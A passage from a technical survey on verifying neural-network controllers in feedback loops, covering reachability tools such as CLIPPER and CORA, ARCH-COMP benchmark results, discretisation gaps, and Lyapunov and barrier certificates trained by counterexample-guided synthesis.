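A perfect verifier returns the exact range of N(x), which is [−1, 1]. If we treat x and N(x) as independent, the largest possible x′ is 1 + 0.5·1 = 1.5 and the smallest is −1.5. But x = 1 and N(x) = 1 never occur together, because N(1) = −1. The verifier's interval does not record which output belongs to which input, so the enclosure grows even though the real set shrinks. Its half-width grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, as fast as the unsafe loop with c = 2.5 really grows, and at step 4 it extends past the safe limit of 5.

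Linear bounds keep the connection between input and output. For x between −r and r, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + r/2, and ReLU(−x) lies between −x/2 and −x/2 + r/2. Subtracting the first from the second gives

−x − r/2 ≤ N(x) ≤ −x + r/2.

As a statement about the network alone, this is worse than the verifier's interval. With r = 1 it allows outputs from −1.5 to 1.5. But the bounds contain x, so most of it cancels when we substitute them into the environment model:

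0.5·x − r/4 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5·x + r/4.

The largest value is r/2 + r/4 = 0.75·r, so the first step gives [−0.75, 0.75]. This lies inside the starting interval, which proves the loop safe forever.

Splitting at zero fixes the status of both neurons, as it did in the unrolled query, and so removes the remaining error. The two halves give [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0], which together are the exact answer.

| Method | Set after one step | Growth factor per step | Half-width after ten steps |
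|---|---|---|---|
| x and N(x) treated as independent | [−1.5, 1.5] | 1.5 | 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 |
| Linear bounds in x | [−0.75, 0.75] | 0.75 | 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056 |
| Linear bounds after splitting at zero | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 |

The linear bounds also depend on the slope of the line below ReLU(x), which can be anything from 0 to 1. The calculation above used 1/2. With slope 0 for both neurons, the set never shrinks. With slope 1, the upper bound becomes x′ ≤ 0.25·x + r/4, which is at most 0.5·r, so the result is exact without any splitting. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes, the α in its name, to tighten its bounds. For most trained networks, no choice of slopes gives an exact result, so tools need splitting as well.

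Where a tool splits matters as much as how often it splits. Suppose we go back to treating x and N(x) as independent, cut [−1, 1] into equal pieces and follow each piece separately. The midpoint of each piece moves towards zero, but the piece's width still grows by half at every step. Keeping every piece within 5 of the centre takes 12 pieces for ten steps and 666 for twenty.

If we merge the pieces after each step and cut the result again, four pieces are enough. The piece [0.5, 1] has outputs in [−1, −0.5], so its next states lie between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The whole set shrinks to three quarters of its size at each step. Twenty steps take 80 small calculations instead of 13,320.

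With several state variables, a box also doesn't record how they depend on each other. For example, if an environment rotates the state by 45° at each step and the starting states form a square, each step needs a box √2 times as wide as the last to contain the rotated square. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

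These losses build up with every step. Marzari and colleagues describe the same buildup in a method that propagates linearised sets through the loop, and say that the splitting needed to control it limits how far the method scales.

### Three families of tools

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) sorts the existing tools by how they represent the network and the environment, which control engineers call the plant.

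Some tools carry one representation through both. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In the running example, the starting interval is x = a, with a between −1 and 1. The linear bounds on the network become −a + 0.5·b, where the new factor b stands for the approximation error. The next state is then

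a + 0.5·(−a + 0.5·b) = 0.5·a + 0.25·b,

which is again at most 0.75 from the centre. The tool keeps the dependence because the same a appears in the state and in the action. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of factors, such as a² or a·b, so it can describe curved sets. POLAR does a similar job with Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error.

Other tools use one method for the network and another for the plant. This makes large networks easier to handle but loses some precision when the results are combined. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network, as α,β-CROWN does, and follows the plant with Taylor models. It substitutes the linear bounds into the Taylor models as formulas, so it does not treat the state and the action as independent. immrax follows a lower and an upper limit for each state variable as though they were a single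 run of a larger system. This resembles the two-corner shortcut for monotone loops described earlier, but immrax does not need the loop to be monotone.

OVERTVerify and OvertPoly belong to the third family, which writes everything as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y = ReLU(z) satisfies

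y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d and y ≤ z − l·(1 − d), with d equal to 0 or 1.

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0, so the encoding is exact. The tools enclose a nonlinear plant between piecewise-linear surfaces and use additional 0-or-1 variables to select the piece. The method is precise, but each 0-or-1 variable can double the number of cases, and the encoding works only for piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU.

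Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes and assign one fixed action to each. The action for any set of states inside one box is then known exactly, so they don't need to bound the network. But the tool has to split the reachable set wherever it crosses a box boundary, so the number of pieces can grow.

### Working backwards from the goal or the danger

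Backward analysis starts from the goal set or the unsafe set and works out which states lead there. Disturbances can give a state several successors, so some runs from that state may reach the set while others do not. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevant states as those from which every run reaches the goal set, or those from which at least one run reaches the unsafe set.

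In the running example with c = 0.5 and a sensor error of up to 0.01, the next state is within 0.005 of 0.5·x. If the set |x| ≤ 0.1 is the goal, the relevant states are those that must enter it in one step, which have |x| ≤ 0.19. If the set is unsafe, the relevant states are those that may enter it in one step, which have |x| ≤ 0.21.

The permitted direction of error also differs. An inexact set of states that must reach the goal has to be too small, because including even one state that misses the goal would invalidate the proof, whereas an inexact set of states that may reach danger has to be too large.

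Backward analysis has received less attention than forward analysis, partly because a network has no simple inverse. A ReLU output of zero, for example, could come from any negative input. A backward step also needs bounds on the network over the same set it is meant to compute, whereas a forward step starts from a known set. The tool therefore has to begin by bounding the network over the whole region in which the system might operate, and bounds over a large region are loose.

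Domain refinement, which Michael Everett and colleagues introduced, reduces this looseness by repeating the calculation over the smaller region that the first attempt returns. Suppose the running example operates within 10 of the centre, and we want to know which states may enter |x| ≤ 1 in one step. The linear bounds with r = 10 place x′ within 2.5 of 0.5·x, so only states with |x| ≤ 7 may enter. Repeating the calculation with r = 7 reduces the bound on |x| to 5.5. The next repetition gives 4.75, and further ones approach 4. The exact bound is 2, and finding it again requires a split at zero. FABRIC extends domain refinement to nonlinear plants and adds three algorithms for the too-small sets, which trade precision against speed.

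FABRIC then combines the two directions. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives an earlier form of the rule for combining them. The user divides a run of T steps into F forward steps from the initial states and B backward steps from the goal. If the forward set after F steps lies inside the backward set after B steps, every run reaches the goal. For safety, the backward steps start from the unsafe set, and the forward and backward sets must not overlap for any step up to T.

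Meeting in the middle reduces the error only when the backward steps lose less precision than the forward steps they replace. With independent intervals in the running example, five forward steps enlarge the starting set 7.6 times, and five backward steps shrink the goal by the same factor. The combined loss is 7.6² ≈ 57.7, the same as for ten forward steps. In the FABRIC paper's experiments, combining forward and backward analysis improved on existing forward analysis.

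Control engineers also have an older approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which naturally works backward. It computes a value at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with four variables needs 10⁸ points, and a drone with twelve needs 10²⁴.

### CLIPPER: splitting states in the middle of a run

CLIPPER, the tool that *Closing the Loop* introduces, takes its model of the plant from the mixed-integer family and its method of calculation from α,β-CROWN. It first unrolls the loop into one graph, as bounded model checking does. Nodes between the copies of the network compute the plant's response:

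x_{t+1} = x_t + δ·(F(x_t) + B·N(x_t) + ε_t).

Here δ is the length of a step, F describes how the state changes without any action, B determines which variables the action affects, and ε_t is a disturbance. The graph expresses the final state as a function of the initial state and the disturbances. A verifier can propagate linear bounds through it as through a single large network, provided every node has linear bounds.

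Verifiers already have such bounds for activation functions, but not for a plant function that mixes several variables. CLIPPER constructs them from a grid. At each grid point it stores a lower and an upper value, chosen so that the surfaces interpolated between these values enclose the function. It then replaces each surface with a single plane by choosing a slope and shifting the plane until it lies above every upper value or below every lower one. Any slope gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for a good slope by gradient steps.

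For example, air resistance grows with speed as x². On [−1, 1], with grid points at −1, 0 and 1, x² lies between |x| − 1/4 and |x|. Horizontal lines that enclose both of these bounds over the whole interval must be at −1/4 and 1, which leaves a gap of 1.25. Splitting the interval at zero lets the lines x − 1/4 and x bound the right half, which reduces the gap there to 0.25.

If the bounds on the whole graph are too loose to decide the requirement, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and tries again on each part. It can make three kinds of cut:

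- It can cut the range of a neuron's input, as verifiers for feed-forward networks do.
- It can cut the set of initial states, which such verifiers also do with their inputs.
- It can cut the set of states at an intermediate step.

The third has no counterpart in feed-forward verification. An intermediate state is the input to a new copy of the network and to every plant function that uses it, so a single cut tightens all of those bounds. The four-piece calculation above benefits in the same way. CLIPPER computes how sensitive the final bound is to each node and cuts the most sensitive one. If the cut falls between two grid lines, CLIPPER enlarges each part to the nearest line. The parts then overlap, which repeats some work but misses no runs.

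CLIPPER computes the reachable states in two passes. The first computes a box for each step from the previous box. It keeps the dependence between state and action within a step but loses it between steps, so it suffers from the wrapping effect. The second pass preserves the dependence between steps by expressing later states as linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances. It is slower, and CLIPPER uses it only at the steps where the first pass fails. The second pass bounds each function over ranges taken from the first pass's boxes. After an intermediate cut, CLIPPER must compute new boxes for each part at all later steps.

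Akinwande and colleagues measured the effect of two of these choices. On a model of a car with four state variables, they compared the single-plane bounds with an alternative that breaks each plant function into simple operations. The single-plane bounds took a seventh of the time but gave a set with 3.3 times the volume. That makes the set about 35% wider per variable, which is a moderate loss of precision.

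They also compared intermediate cuts with cuts to the initial states alone, allowing 96 parts in each case. Intermediate cuts reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 for the car and 1.7 for a rotating body with six state variables. This is a reduction of only 8% to 9% per variable, much less than in the one-dimensional example, and the running time increased by 15% to 25%.

On the main benchmarks, CLIPPER never split a neuron. In the car model, only 7 of 500 neurons had uncertain status in the first pass, and most of the error came from the plant. These tests therefore do not show how well the tool chooses between the two kinds of split when a large network causes most of the error.

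### Results on twelve discretised benchmarks

The usual benchmarks come from the neural network controller category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve benchmarks and names reinforcement learning as the training method for only two, spacecraft docking and robot navigation. Several other controllers learned to imitate a conventional controller, but the training method does not change the verification problem.

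Akinwande and colleagues used nine of the twelve benchmarks, which give twelve instances because two of them include several controllers. They count an instance as solved if the tool produces a proof or, where the requirement is false, a usable reachable set. Four of the twelve requirements are false in their version. Separating the proofs gives a clearer picture:

| Tool | Solved, of 12 | Proofs, of the 8 requirements that hold |
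|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 |

No tool solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking instance. Akinwande and colleagues count both requirements as holding, but in this version of the benchmarks the only evidence is that random sampling found no violation.

CLIPPER's clearest advantage is over the mixed-integer tools. It supports all twelve instances, while they support only four, mainly because the controllers in the other eight use smooth activation functions. On the four instances they support, CLIPPER is at least 3.5 times faster, and on the car model it takes 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 for OvertPoly.

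The comparison with CORA is closer. CORA is faster on the car model (13 seconds) and on both navigation controllers. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect, because the sets in these benchmarks rotate as the vehicle turns and CLIPPER reports only boxes. CLIPPER does better on an airplane with twelve and a rotating body with six state variables, where CORA reached no usable result.

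CORA, immrax and CROWN-Reach entered the competition as continuous-time tools, but for their comparison Akinwande and colleagues ran them on discrete-time versions of the problems, which required changing CROWN-Reach's source code. They checked the other settings against each tool's own competition scripts.

### What discrete time leaves unproved

The competition's benchmarks describe physical systems that change continuously. The network reads the state at regular intervals, and its action stays constant until the next reading. To obtain a discrete-time system, Akinwande and colleagues applied the forward Euler rule:

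x(k + 1) = x(k) + δ·f(x(k)),

where f is the rate of change at the start of the interval. The rule assumes that this rate stays constant throughout the interval.

A proof about the discrete system leaves two gaps. First, it does not cover what happens between readings. For example, a pendulum that swings once per second looks motionless to someone who checks it once per second. A continuous-time tool therefore also computes what Kresse and colleagues call a tube, a set that contains every state the system passes through between two readings. Second, the Euler rule is only approximate, so the computed state can be wrong even at a reading.

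This second gap can change whether a requirement holds. One benchmark, TORA, is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside. In two of its instances, the cart must reach a given combination of position and velocity within five seconds. CORA proves that both requirements hold in continuous time, but both are false in the Euler version.

The difference comes from the spring. A real frictionless spring conserves energy, but the Euler rule multiplies the size of the oscillation by √(1 + δ²) at each step. With δ = 0.5 seconds, the factor is 1.118 per step and about 3.05 over ten steps. The rotating weight can change the cart's velocity by at most 0.05 per step, which is too little to compensate. By the second step the oscillation is too large for the goal region, so no controller could succeed.

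The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the reported proofs. In the remaining TORA instance, the position p and the velocity v must stay between −2 and 2. The appendix gives a step of δ = 1 second, a starting position between 0.6 and 0.7 and a starting velocity between −0.7 and −0.6. Applying the Euler rule three times gives the position

2·(v − p) + s,

where s is the effect of the rotating weight and is never larger than 0.3 in size. Since 2·(v − p) is at most −2.4, the position is at most −2.1 after three steps, which violates the requirement from every starting state. Yet the results table lists proofs from five tools. Either the experiments used a different step length from the one in the appendix, or all five results are wrong. The first is far more likely, but until someone clears it up, this instance should not count as a proof about the system described. Leaving it out lowers every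 tool's total except CROWN-Reach's by one and does not change CLIPPER's lead over CORA.

### The competition's own results

The competition's continuous-time results show which tasks are hard in their original form. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools on the same twelve benchmarks as in 2025. CORA's verdicts did not change between the two years. It proved the requirement in 14 of 23 instances, found a violation in 7 and reached no answer in 2. The table compares its 2026 results with those on the Euler versions.

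| Benchmark | Euler version | Continuous time (CORA, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, reaching a goal (two controllers) | Requirement is false | Proved in 2 and 5 seconds |
| Single pendulum | Requirement is false | Proved in 4 seconds |
| Airplane | Requirement is false | Violation found in 7 seconds |
| Attitude control (the rotating body) | Proved by three tools, but not CORA | Proved in 5 seconds |
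| Quadrotor | No tool has an answer | Proved in 33 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | No tool has an answer | No answer after 95 seconds |

Thus only the Euler version of the quadrotor is too hard to verify. A discrete-time system is not always easier to verify than the continuous one it approximates, and a result for one does not carry over to the other.

CORA could not verify docking in either form. The plant is simple, with four state variables and the same linear equations as in the docking proof by k-induction, but the network has two layers of 256 neurons and the starting positions cover a square 36 metres wide. Sasaki and colleagues report that simulated runs look stable while CORA's computed set "explodes over time". The requirement also leaves very little margin, because it limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. At the nearest starting position, the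 limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest allowed start is 0.396, so an over-approximation of less than 0.01 metres per second is enough to cause a false alarm.

Some of CORA's proofs cover only part of the named benchmark. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, CORA needed the starting set reduced to 40% of its original width in each of four variables, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the benchmark lets the pilot choose among several accelerations each second. CORA checked only two fixed rules, always taking the middle value or always taking the one that brings the aircraft closer together, so its results don't cover a pilot who varies the choice.

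Even in continuous time, two tools can verify different systems for the same benchmark. The tool immrax cannot model an action that stays constant between readings, so it assumes that the network responds continuously. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this assumption changed the results for the single pendulum and attitude control benchmarks.

The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture and task, steering a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The developers trained one with standard reinforcement learning. For the other, they represented uncertainty about each state as a set during training and updated the weights using the whole set. CORA proved that both controllers meet the requirement, but it took 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the other.

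## Certificates that reduce an endless run to a one-step check

Reachability tools compute a set of states for each step of the loop, and errors in those sets can build up. A certificate avoids computing these sets by using a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies a few conditions. Each condition concerns a single state or a state and its successor, but together the conditions imply a property of every run.

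### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function proves that runs converge to a resting state x*, called the equilibrium. It behaves like a measure of the energy left in the system. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, give these conditions for discrete time:

V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other state x,

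V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x).

Here x′ is the state after x, and κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The conditions must hold throughout a set S that no run leaves. Applying the third condition t times gives

V(x_t) ≤ (1 − κ)^t·V(x₀),

and the right-hand side shrinks towards 0. If V is continuous and S is closed and bounded, V can be close to 0 only near x*, so the run converges to x*.

A barrier function proves safety by separating the states that runs can reach from the unsafe ones. It needs two thresholds, β and a larger number α:

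V(x) ≤ β for every initial state,

V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state,

if V(x) ≤ β, then V(x′) ≤ β.

V(x) is at or below β at the start of every run, and no step raises it above β, so no run reaches an unsafe state, where V exceeds β. The states with V(x) ≤ β form an inductive invariant defined by a single threshold on V. Some authors reverse the signs, so that safe states have values of zero or more.

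In the running example, let V(x) = |x|. With c = 0.5, the next state is 0.5·x, so V halves at every step and meets the Lyapunov conditions with κ = 0.5. If runs start within 4 of the centre, V is also a barrier function for the safe range |x| ≤ 5, with β = 4 and α = 5. With c = 2.5, V grows by half at every step, for example from 4 to 6 when x = 4, so it is neither a Lyapunov function nor a barrier function.

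Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas for reach-avoid requirements. They keep the two threshold conditions of the barrier function and replace the third with

V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β,

where ε is a fixed positive number. If V has a lower bound, it cannot fall by ε forever, so every run must reach the goal, and V stays below α on the way.

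This condition implies a deadline for reaching the goal, but often a very loose one. In the running example with c = 0.5 and the goal |x| ≤ 0.1, V falls by at least 0.05 at every step outside the goal. This guarantees that a run starting within 4 of the centre reaches the goal within 78 steps, although the slowest such run takes only 6. Mandal and colleagues use ε = 10⁻⁷ in their experiments. If V varies by 1 outside the goal, that allows up to ten million steps.

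The condition also does not apply once a run reaches the goal, so it proves safety only until then. That is enough if the task ends at the goal, as in spacecraft docking.

### Adding a disturbance

Suppose something pushes the state by up to 0.5 at each step, so that

x′ = 0.5·x + d, with |d| ≤ 0.5.

Then |x′| is at most 0.5·|x| + 0.5. If |x| ≤ 1, this bound is at most 1, so no run leaves the set |x| ≤ 1 and the system is still safe. If |x| > 1, the bound is less than |x|, so V falls. Inside the set, V can rise, for example when the disturbance moves the state from 0 to 0.5. If d is always 0.5, a run that starts at 1 stays there forever, so convergence to zero is no longer guaranteed.

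With the same constant push, a run that starts at 5 continues with 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on. V falls at every step but never reaches 1, because each fall is half the size of the last. To exclude such runs, the conditions above require V to fall by a fixed fraction or a fixed amount.

Li and colleagues give a general rule. If a disturbance can add at most v to V in one step, so that

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + v,

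then no run leaves the set V(x) ≤ ρ as long as ρ is at least v/κ and each step stays within the region where the inequality holds. Here v = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, which gives ρ = 1, as calculated by hand. The rule needs a fixed bound on the disturbance. For random disturbances without one, researchers use certificates that limit V's expected value instead.

A numerical tolerance weakens a proof in the same way a disturbance does. In the tutorial's first Lyapunov example, the verifier checks that V(x′) − (1 − κ)·V(x) is below 10⁻⁶, with κ = 0.1. The tolerance is needed because the expression equals 0 at the equilibrium, so requiring a value strictly below 0 would fail there. By the rule with v = 10⁻⁶, the check proves that V settles at or below 10⁻⁵ for runs that stay in the region, which is slightly weaker than convergence to 0.

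### One query on a composed network

The Lyapunov condition compares V at two different states, while a verifier expects one network with one input. The solution is to build a larger network that starts from x:

1. The controller computes the action N(x).
2. The dynamics compute the next state x′ from x and N(x).
3. One copy of the certificate computes V(x), and a second copy computes V(x′).
4. The output is F(x) = V(x′) − (1 − κ)·V(x).

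The precondition limits x to a region, and the postcondition is F(x) > 0. An UNSAT result means the condition holds for every state in the region. The composed network is feed-forward and contains the agent only once, so any verifier that supports the operations in the dynamics can handle it.

In the running example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so each copy of the certificate has two neurons and the composed network has six. With c = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the composed network outputs F(x) = −0.4·|x|, which is never positive.

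Even this small query is difficult to verify with linear bounds near the equilibrium. If an interval has 0 in its interior, a line that stays above V(x′) = 0.5·|x| over the interval must be positive at 0, and a line that stays below V(x) can be at most 0 there. The upper bound on F(0) is therefore positive however small the interval is, and the verifier cannot decide. Splitting the interval exactly at 0 solves the problem.

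In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues, a separate group from Reinfier's developers, modified α,β-CROWN to prioritize cuts at the equilibrium. Other tools exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the check.

### Finding the region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which runs converge to the equilibrium. A certificate usually covers only part of it. The natural candidate for that part is a set of the form V(x) < ρ, but its shape depends on V, and most verifiers accept only boxes.

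Earlier methods first checked that V falls everywhere in a box B, and then kept the largest set V(x) < ρ that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues replaced both steps with one condition, which must hold for every x in B:

(F(x) ≤ 0 and x′ is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

Let S be the states in B with V(x) < ρ. From any state x in S, the next state is in B and has a value no higher than V(x), so it is also in S. Every run that starts in S stays there and converges.

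The new condition is easier to satisfy, because V only has to decrease inside S, and it can certify a larger region. Yang and colleagues give the example x′ = 0.9·x in two dimensions, where B is the square from −1 to 1 in each direction and V(x) = x₁² + x₂². The older method certifies the disc of radius 1, which covers 79% of the square, while the new condition certifies the whole square because no step leaves it.

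A binary search can find the largest ρ that passes, because the next state only has to stay in the fixed box B, so lowering ρ only removes states from the check. Binary search does not work for inductive invariants in general.

In the tutorial, Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN first tries a gradient attack, then computes bounds and splits the box, and that it can process tens of thousands of smaller boxes at a time on a graphics processor. A smaller box needs no further work if V is at least ρ throughout it. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

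One condition in the tutorial, the one for control barrier functions, does not involve the agent. It requires only that each safe state has some available action that keeps the system safe. Engineers use these functions to correct an agent's actions while it runs, but verifying one does not show that the agent would choose safe actions by itself.

### Training a certificate on its counterexamples

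For most loops nobody can write down a suitable V, so researchers train a neural network to serve as V. The usual method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which a training algorithm adjusts V to satisfy the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier then searches the whole region for a violation. If the verifier finds one, the violating state joins the training data and the cycle repeats.

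The delayed version of the running example, with x′ = y and y′ = 0.5·x, shows the cycle with a single trainable number, b, in the candidate V = |x| + b·|y|.

| Attempt | Counterexample (x, y) | Next state | Change in V | What it requires of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | stays at 1 | b > 1 |
| b = 2.5 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | rises from 1 to 1.25 | b < 2 |
| b = 1.5 | none | – | falls by at least a quarter | – |

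The third attempt succeeds because the new value, |y| + 0.75·|x|, is at most 0.75·V. A trained certificate has hundreds of weights or more, so correcting a violation at one state can cause a violation at another, and the cycle may never finish.

Mandal and colleagues run the verifier Marabou in every round and add several states near each counterexample, so that the network does not just memorise one point. Yang and colleagues use gradient attacks during training and run the verifier only at the end. Training then takes less computation, and in their experiments the attacks found enough counterexamples to guide it.

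A third approach, certified training, uses the verifier's bounds directly. It divides the region into boxes, computes the worst possible violation in each, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Li and colleagues report that a model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained with CEGIS.

Researchers also make some conditions true by design. Yang and colleagues build V from a network φ as

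V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖M·(x − x*)‖₁,

where M is a trainable matrix that never maps a nonzero vector to zero, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of a vector's entries. This V is 0 at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else whatever the weights are, so only the decrease condition needs checking.

Mandal and colleagues wrap the certificate in a filter that returns −10 in the goal region and 1.2 in the unsafe region. They set β to 1 and α to 1.00001, so the condition on unsafe states holds automatically.

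Both groups train the controller together with the certificate, so their proofs apply to the resulting controller, which may behave differently from an agent trained for reward alone.

### The 2024 experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested their method on the spacecraft docking task. Their controller was the same size as the one in the k-induction proof (two hidden layers of 20 neurons), and their certificate had two hidden layers of 30 neurons. They ran five trials for each starting region, each limited to 12 hours.

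Without the filter, only one trial succeeded, for starting positions within 1 metre of the target in each direction. With the filter, all five trials succeeded for positions within 2 metres, taking two hours on average. Some succeeded for 3 metres, but none did for 4 or 5 metres.

To cover more starting positions, the researchers trained several pairs of controllers and certificates. The first controller brings the spacecraft from a small region to the dock, the second brings it from a larger region to a state the first certificate covers, and so on. Five pairs covered starting positions within 11 metres in each direction and took a little over 5.7 hours to produce. The verified agent is therefore a set of five networks and a rule for switching between them.

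Yang and colleagues worked with higher-dimensional systems and with controllers that cannot observe the full state, a setting called output feedback. In this setting, a second network, called an observer, estimates the state from sensor readings. The certificate then has to cover both the true state and the estimation error. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) notes that this adds input dimensions and another network to the query.

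| System | What the controller receives | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 39 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | Full state (six variables) | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | Six distance readings from a laser sensor | 8.9 hours |

With full state feedback, the certified region for both the pendulum and the vehicle contained the regions found by all the earlier methods compared. In the angle-only test, the motor could apply at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, while earlier studies with full state feedback had allowed more than eight times the torque needed.

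The largest system had eight dimensions, including the estimation errors, and Yang and colleagues name dimensionality as the main remaining limit. They also found that a competing tool from 2023 had skipped parts of the region when it verified a six-variable aircraft model. After the error was fixed, the tool could no longer find a certificate for the model.

### Hyperlyve: checking a certificate piece by piece

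*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the regions on which a ReLU certificate V is linear and checks each one separately. Apart from at the equilibrium, V is positive throughout a region if it is positive at every corner. Along a run, V changes at the rate ∇V·f(x), where ∇V is the slope of V and f(x) is the state's rate of change. Since ∇V is constant within a region, the tool only has to bound f, which includes the controller.

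Hyperlyve works in continuous time and takes the controller as given, so it can check an already trained agent. But most of its test systems have no neural controller. The table shows the two that do and the two largest of the others by number of regions or variables. The third column gives the time for the full cycle of training and checking. The last three columns compare the time to verify the finished certificate, with a one-hour limit.

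| System | Certificate (hidden layers) | Full cycle | Hyperlyve | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables, controller with 2 layers of 6 neurons | 8, 8 | 11 s | 6.5 s | 14.7 s | 6.9 s |
| Robot arm, 4 variables, controller with 4 layers of 64 neurons | 14, 14, 14 | 3,194 s | 143.2 s | No answer | No answer |
| Lorenz system, 3 variables, no controller | 24, 24 | 43 s | 11.7 s | 32.7 s | 8.4 s |
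| Epidemic model, 10 variables, no controller | 8, 8, 8 | 77 s | About 3 s | No answer | No answer |

These results improve on the 2024 work in speed and, for systems without a neural controller, in the number of variables. Hyperlyve does not replace that work, because it proves convergence without an unsafe set and does not train controllers. Neither Mandal and colleagues nor Yarbrough and colleagues verified the original, larger docking network, and CORA could not verify it either.

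Counterexamples become harder to find as a certificate improves. For an early candidate certificate for the robot arm, Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found a violation in under three seconds. For a late one, Hyperlyve took 13.2 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds, while Vibecheck found nothing within an hour. Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample from every region that fails, which provides many more examples for the next round of training. It returned 545 for the early candidate.

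Yarbrough and colleagues say that their tool certifies the whole box it is given, and that this usually makes the certified volume much larger than in methods that certify a region of attraction. The comparison is misleading because the tool doesn't establish that runs stay in the box, and V may behave in any way outside it. The tool checks only that V is 0 at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and falling throughout the box.

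One of their own test systems shows the problem:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁·x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂,

where the dot means rate of change. On the box from −10 to 10 in each direction, a run that starts at (9, 10) leaves immediately, and x₁ grows to about 7,300 before it returns. The run does converge, but a certificate on the box cannot prove it. Without a separate check that runs stay inside, the certified region is only the largest set V(x) < ρ that fits in the box.

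The proof also leaves out states within 10⁻⁶ of the equilibrium in every variable. The competing tools use much larger cutoffs, from about 10⁻⁴ to 0.1, although the largest applies to a rescaled certificate.

### What the extra network costs

Marzari and colleagues object that certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Someone has to find V, and if V is a neural network, verifying it is a hard problem too. The verification query also has to include the dynamics, so a certificate depends on the environment model as much as any other closed-loop proof does.

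In the docking experiment, the controllers that docked reliably in simulation took at least 50 steps on average. Unrolling a 40-neuron controller for 50 steps would require 2,000 neurons and cover only those 50 steps. The composed query has 160 neurons, from one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, and covers runs of any length.

Safety over unlimited time is undecidable in general, but checking a given ReLU certificate for a piecewise-linear loop is a finite problem. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that even checking whether such a certificate is positive is co-NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as verifying a single invocation of an agent.

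Nobody has to trust the training that produces a certificate, because a sound verifier rejects bad ones. Other people can check a good certificate with a different verifier without repeating the training. However, V has to meet the certificate's conditions at every state in its region, including states that no run would reach, and this can rule out certificates for agents that are safe.

### When the search for a certificate fails

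A SAT answer to the composed query proves that the candidate V is not a certificate, but does not show that the agent fails. In the delayed example, the candidate with b = 1 fails at (0, 1), although every run converges. Yarbrough and colleagues give another example in the two-variable system above, where all runs converge but a candidate with eight neurons violated the conditions in 10 of its 16 regions.

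A search may also fail because it covers the wrong kind of function. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo proved that this system has no polynomial Lyapunov function for the whole plane. However, Fossil, a tool that searches for polynomials, found one for the box from −10 to 10 in 11.6 seconds. It ran out of time when Yarbrough and colleagues made the box ten times as wide in one direction, but a timeout does not show whether a suitable polynomial exists there.

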